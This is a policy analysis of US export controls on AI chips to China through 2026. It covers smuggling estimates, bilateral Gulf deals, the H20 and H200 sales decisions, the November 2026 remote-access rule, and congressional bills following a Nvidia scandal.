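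Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used more recent cases and estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first method added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing, about 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then adjusted that total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. A weighted blend of the two gave about 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

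Epoch AI also converted the CNAS estimate, and one by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, into the same unit:

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI reused parts of the CNAS model for its market estimate. Two cases also make up nearly 90 percent of the chips on Epoch AI's list of diversions. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud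 company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap is suspicious, but it does not show where the remaining chips went.

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of it, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The exact median of its estimate therefore deserves little weight. The claim that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips is much better supported, since even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is nearly six times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country.

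These cases also weaken Sacks's argument about counting racks. In Megaspeed's case, a count revealed the gap, but only after the chips had gone. Nvidia sent staff to check the installation of one smuggler's 2,400 H100s because the order was so large, yet Epoch AI still lists those chips as diverted.

The Diffusion Rule would probably have made the biggest smuggling schemes harder. A front company buying tens of thousands of chips would have needed a licence or validated status, and an official might have asked why it had no facility to house them. The rule would have done much less to stop the Chinese dealers who told reporters that they sold 200 or 300 chips at a time, because smugglers could have obtained that many under the low-volume exception.

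The Carnegie Endowment argued that restricting one suspicious country after another would not work either. The Biden administration added controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly out of concern about diversion to China, and smuggling then grew in Southeast Asia. Carnegie predicted that controls there would shift smuggling again, perhaps to India or Latin America. The sequence fits the argument but does not prove that the 2023 controls caused the shift, because Southeast Asia was also building data centres very quickly, which would have attracted smugglers anyway.

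### Can bilateral deals do the job?

The Trump administration at first negotiated with individual governments instead of writing a general rule. During the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced a giant AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company, Humain, announced plans to buy several hundred thousand chips over five years.

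It took until November for the Commerce Department to approve sales to the two companies themselves, of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. A Blackwell chip performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so each approval was worth:

35,000 × 2,500 ÷ 989 ≈ 88,500 H100-equivalents

G42's allotment under the deal is well above the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for an entire country, but well below the 320,000 chips that a single company with national validated status could have held there by 2027. G42 could have applied for that status, so the deal did not clearly give it more chips than the Biden rule would have. The deal did, however, spare G42 the standard conditions and growth schedule.

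The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. Such a deal can go further than a general rule because officials can tailor the terms to one buyer and ask for things unrelated to chip security. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, recent licences required the Emirates to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Tom's Hardware suggested that such a condition would double the price of the chips for other countries. A buyer would need twice the money, but this overstates the cost because the buyer would own the American investment and might profit from it.

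The weakness of deals is that a government can manage only a few of them. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the Biden administration needed months to help arrange one agreement between Microsoft and G42, and never reached a broader one with the Emirates. Four departments can object to a large licence application or add conditions to it. Carnegie doubted that they could handle dozens of negotiations and thousands of licences at once, and feared that officials would trade access to chips for minor concessions such as soybean purchases.

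A careful agreement with Abu Dhabi also does nothing about a front company in Singapore. The Gulf deals may well keep 70,000 chips secure in known buildings, but most of the chips on Epoch AI's list were never near those buildings. A general rule has a clear advantage here because it applies even to buyers US officials don't yet know about.

### The draft of March 2026 and what followed

In early 2026 the Commerce Department tried to turn its Gulf approach into a general system. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on 6 March that officials had drafted a rule requiring American approval for almost all exports of AI chips, to any country. Alper and Nellis of Reuters, citing a draft document, reported that the strictest conditions would apply to 200,000 chips or more, for which the foreign government might have to invest in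 American data centres or give security guarantees. Freifeld, also of Reuters, later reported that foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get a faster review.

The draft was stricter in one respect than the rule it was meant to replace, because even German and Japanese companies would have needed approval. The Commerce Department denied that it was returning to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" in a statement on 5 March. But it confirmed that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach behind the Middle East agreements.

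The department withdrew the draft rule on 13 March. A US official told Freifeld that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft", while a former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreements inside the administration. The official notice gave no further explanation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Three days later the department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export, as described in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

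*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule BIS finally issued in November 2026, drops worldwide licensing and returns to listing risky countries. Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The five listed countries include Brazil, which is in one of the regions where Carnegie had expected smuggling to go next. The Commerce secretary can add countries after consulting other officials, and BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements. This should let BIS respond faster than before when smugglers move to a new country, but it will still be responding after they have moved.

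The rule does more to restrict rented computing power, which the smuggling estimates leave out. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. The new rule requires a licence if the exporter knows that a data centre will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among them. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

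According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also kept the part of the Diffusion Rule that applies US controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whichever country they are going to. But the limits on where American cloud companies can build are gone. If these companies report what they ship, they can put as many chips as they like in Malaysia or Brazil without a licence. Anthropic had wanted the Diffusion Rule to prevent this offshoring.

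## The shift to selling chips to China

The Diffusion Rule left open one legal way to sell AI chips to China. Nvidia could sell the H20, which it had designed for Chinese customers, without a licence because the chip's total processing performance of 2,368 was only about half the level at which the chip controls began. By early April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. That month the Institute for Progress published *The H20 Problem*, which called the sales a strategic mistake and argued that they were probably illegal.

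### Why the H20 mattered

| Chip | Operations per second at 16 bits | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 trillion | 4.0 terabytes per second |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 4.8 terabytes per second |

Training a model is mostly arithmetic, at which the H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's speed. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, depends more on memory. A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). For each token the chip has to read the model's weights out of its memory, and it does so little arithmetic with each weight that it spends much of its time waiting for the next. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes,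 the most a single user could get is:

- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second
- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

This matches the 20 percent advantage IFP cited. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again.

IFP cared about inference because developers had started using it to improve their models as well as to serve customers. Models wrote synthetic training data, or attempted problems repeatedly and learned from the successes. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also gave better answers when they ran for longer. IFP therefore wanted BIS to add memory bandwidth to its technical thresholds. Alternatively, BIS could control any data-centre chip packaged with the high-bandwidth memory that it already restricted when sold separately.

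### Nearly 500 data centres

IFP thought BIS could stop the order without a new rule. An existing regulation banned the export of even uncontrolled chips to China for use in a "supercomputer". It defined this as a system that performs at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP credited each H20 with 74 trillion such operations and assumed a price of $12,000:

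- Limit per site: 200,000 ÷ 74 ≈ 2,700 chips
- Size of the order: $16 billion ÷ $12,000 ≈ 1.33 million chips
- Sites needed: 1.33 million ÷ 2,700 ≈ 494

The three companies would have had to build 494 separate small data centres to stay legal, although AI companies normally prefer a few large ones. Spreading the chips out within one building would not have helped much, since IFP estimated that 2,700 of them fill only about 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles.

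The figure of 74 trillion favours IFP's case because it applies to TF32, a format that rounds numbers to 19 bits before multiplying them. With Nvidia's figure of 44 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the limit rises to about 4,500 chips and the number of sites falls to about 290, still far more than anyone was likely to build. A better defence for the buyers would have been that inference rarely needs thousands of chips working together, so a hall full of H20s might count as many small systems.

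IFP also suspected that Tencent had already broken the rule. Tencent's published code mentioned H20s in connection with its model Hunyuan-Large. IFP calculated that 2,700 H20s would have needed four to nine months to train the model, and inferred that Tencent had used a larger cluster. This is weaker evidence, because the code covered only fine-tuning (adjusting a model after its main training) and Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took.

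On 9 April NPR reported that the administration had backed away from restricting the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Within a week Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the chip after all, for the supercomputer-related reasons IFP had set out. IFP's report came out too soon before the disclosure to have influenced the decision much, but the decision suggests that officials read the regulation the same way IFP did. Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion, and its shares fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading, as Fortune (2025) reported.

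### From a ban to a revenue share

The ban lasted three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales, in a post that also described a meeting between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump. In August the government asked for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Later that month, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had stated this as an "expectation" but had not published a regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so such a regulation could have been challenged.

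Chinese regulators then barred imports of the H20 themselves, and the debate shifted to the B30A, a better chip that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. The B30A was a reduced version of Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip, the B300. It would have offered half the performance at half the price, so a buyer could make up the difference by ordering twice as many. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, published by the Institute for Progress on 25 October 2025, Tim Fist and his co-authors examined nine scenarios for 2026. With no exports, the United States would gain about 30 times as much new AI computing power as China. With modest exports, the ratio would fall to four, and in the worst case China would gain slightly more than the United States, as the news report *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* described.

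In November, Trump refused to allow the sale. The Decoder, which cited IFP's report, noted that Nvidia had already sent samples to some Chinese customers and was still adjusting the design, hoping the policy would change.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, each chip must pass through the US for inspection, where the government collects the money as an import duty. Collecting it when the chips arrive from Taiwan probably gets around the ban on export taxes. Also on 8 December, the Justice Department unsealed a guilty plea in a case about smuggling H100s and H200s to China.

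Stapp ended his post on the decision by asking why the United States would throw away its computing advantage. The post, which thezvi quoted, is his only known comment on chip exports.

Stapp's figure of six times the H20's power refers to processing power, which matters most for training. The H200 has only 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the H20. The decision therefore helped Chinese companies a great deal if they wanted to train models, but little if they wanted to run them and could get H20s.

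IFP's paper from the day before had reached a similar conclusion in more detail. Khan and colleagues noted that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. They estimated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50 percent more money, some of which Beijing would probably pay.

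For inference they had to deal with Nvidia's marketing, which credited Blackwell systems with 30 times the H200's performance. They divided this figure by three factors:

- 2, because American companies were not yet using Blackwell's fast 4-bit arithmetic at scale
- 3.5, because Nvidia had tested a task that needs many tightly linked chips, and had linked the H200s poorly
- 2.5, because H200s are cheaper.

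30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) ≈ 1.7

The second factor is the most doubtful. Nvidia now supports close links between only eight H200s, so a Chinese buyer would have to build larger groups without Nvidia's help or limit itself to tasks that don't need them. The paper allowed for this by estimating Blackwell's advantage at up to five times for the work that suits it best.

According to the paper's summary, unlimited H200 sales would have cut the American lead in new computing power for 2026 from 21 to 49 times down to 1.2 to 6.7 times. The body of the paper gives 1.3 as the lowest figure. The range is wide because nobody knew how many chips China would buy or how soon American companies would use 4-bit arithmetic. When the news broke, Fist also wrote that the importance of the decision depended on the number of chips.

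### The case for selling

The administration mainly argued that selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on Nvidia's chips and software, depriving Huawei of customers and of the money and feedback that would improve its products. David Sacks defended the H200 decision on these grounds, saying that the United States could take market share by selling "lagging chips", according to Stocktwits' *White House AI Czar Sounds Alarm On Nvidia*. Officials also thought Huawei was catching up. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes reports that they considered Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system as good as Nvidia's NVL72 and expected Huawei's output to reach "a few million" chips in 2026. But CloudMatrix links 384 chips and the NVL72 only 72, so matching it is poor evidence that Huawei could supply many such systems.

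IFP replied that Huawei could already sell every chip it made. It said that Chinese companies would use Nvidia's chips in addition to Huawei's, and that Beijing would protect Huawei's sales with purchasing rules whatever Washington did. IFP acknowledged that a total ban might help Huawei if Beijing responded by steering Huawei's chips to expert users such as DeepSeek, who would improve the software. But Beijing had pressed DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips even while the company had Nvidia's.

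Chinese commentators gave another reason to doubt the dependence argument. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of the Chinese debate about the H200, reports that sceptics cite the H20 as proof that Washington can withdraw access at any time. A buyer who expects to be cut off will keep Huawei as a second supplier, so each American reversal makes dependence less likely. Within days of the announcement, Sacks himself said China apparently did not want the H200, because it wanted "semiconductor independence".

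The revenue argument is simpler. CNBC expected H200 sales of about $3.5 billion a quarter, which would bring the government roughly $875 million. Those sums are substantial for Nvidia and the Treasury, but small compared with the $320 billion that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. The net gain is even smaller if Nvidia could have sold the same capacity to those companies.

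The best strategic argument for selling was that a ban risked escalation. Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, argued that American policy had aimed to stop China building its own frontier AI while leaving the rest of its economy alone. If the US banned a chip sold for running models, Leicht argued, Beijing would conclude that the aim was now to hold back China's growth in general. One of thezvi's readers went further and compared the controls with the American embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor. The reader added that China has more reason to leave Taiwan's chip factories intact if it can buy what they make.

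Leicht's argument is persuasive for the H20, although IFP's point about the use of inference in training weakens it. His argument does not apply to the H200, which is as good as the H100 for training models. The argument from peaceful trade applies to both chips, but it depends on trade being reliable, and the US government had reversed its H20 policy twice in four months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also objected that the United States had received no concession from China in return for the H200.

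The importance of chip sales to China depends partly on how fast AI improves. A Brookings article, drawing on work by Sullivan and Feldman, argued that looser controls may make sense if superintelligence is not close, because market share would then last longer than a temporary lead in computing power. Anthropic had defended the Diffusion Rule on the assumption that superintelligence was close.

### The January 2026 licences

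On 13 January 2026 BIS issued a rule under which it reviews each application to sell chips up to the level of the H200 or AMD's MI325X. Exports of a chip to China cannot exceed half the volume that American customers have received. The applicant must also certify that the sale will not leave American customers with fewer chips or longer waits.

IFP estimated that the rule could permit up to a million H200s, about four times what Chinese factories could make that year. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* put the limit at 900,000, or about two years of Chinese production. The comparisons differ mainly because Chinese output is uncertain. IFP's earlier estimates of it ranged from about 227,000 to 606,000 Hopper-equivalents a year.

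The condition about American customers turned an old IFP argument into a legal test. In the H20 report, IFP had claimed that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so production for China displaced production for the United States and its allies. That argument was too simple for chips already in stock, such as the H20s that Nvidia could not ship in April 2025, because American buyers wanted faster ones.

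IFP drew this distinction itself in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, published on 27 March 2026. It found only weak evidence that exporting H200s already in stock would deprive Americans of chips. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and its recorded sales of H100s and H200s had dropped from 791,000 in one quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But Chinese buyers were paying about $27,000 a chip, while American online prices were $30,000 or more. Some Americans might have bought at the lower price, but confirming that would require Nvidia's private order books.

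The evidence was strong for newly made H200s. They need the same memory, factory time and packaging as newer chips, and suppliers had sold out of all three for much of 2026. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a Blackwell B200 uses eight of the same kind, so:

100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

Since a B200 is more than twice as powerful, the United States would lose 1.7 units of computing power for every unit China gained. This assumes that memory makers cannot add capacity and that the B200s would otherwise have gone to Americans. Both assumptions were close to the truth in early 2026, though memory makers were adding capacity.

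Nvidia's behaviour that spring supports IFP's argument. By 24 February it had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By early March it had made about 250,000 new H200s, then stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. It reportedly used the capacity to make its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, for American demand. In mid-March Huang said that Beijing had given approval and that H200 production would restart.

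### The Nvidia affair and the defence bill

Congress was moving to restrict these sales before the scandal at Nvidia. In July 2026 legislators tried to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

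Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November after reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, according to a Reuters story in The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips unaccounted for.

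The affair has little bearing on whether selling H200s is wise, but it changed the politics. On 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China. Some legislators blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for weak oversight of Nvidia, and White House officials discussed whether to push him out. Members of Congress pressed for at least four bills:

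- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track them.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad, a problem BIS addressed itself a week later in its November rule.

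Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave the chip measures out of the defence bill because they would harm the American industry. Scissors and Wong (2026) replied in effect, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, that Washington could not win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

Two House committees interviewed Huang on 1 December, and he was due before the Senate Banking Committee two days later, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed the chip bills for the first time on the day of that hearing. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add three of the bills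 to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The leaders had not released the text by 4 December.

As Faisal describes it, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration has kept Blackwell out of China so far, but IAPS noted in its analysis of the January rule that no law required it to. McGuire had warned that a policy of always selling China chips 18 months behind the best would allow Blackwell sales as early as mid-2026. The bill would block those sales until about mid-2028. It would still allow case-by-case sales of the H200, the chip Stapp objected to.
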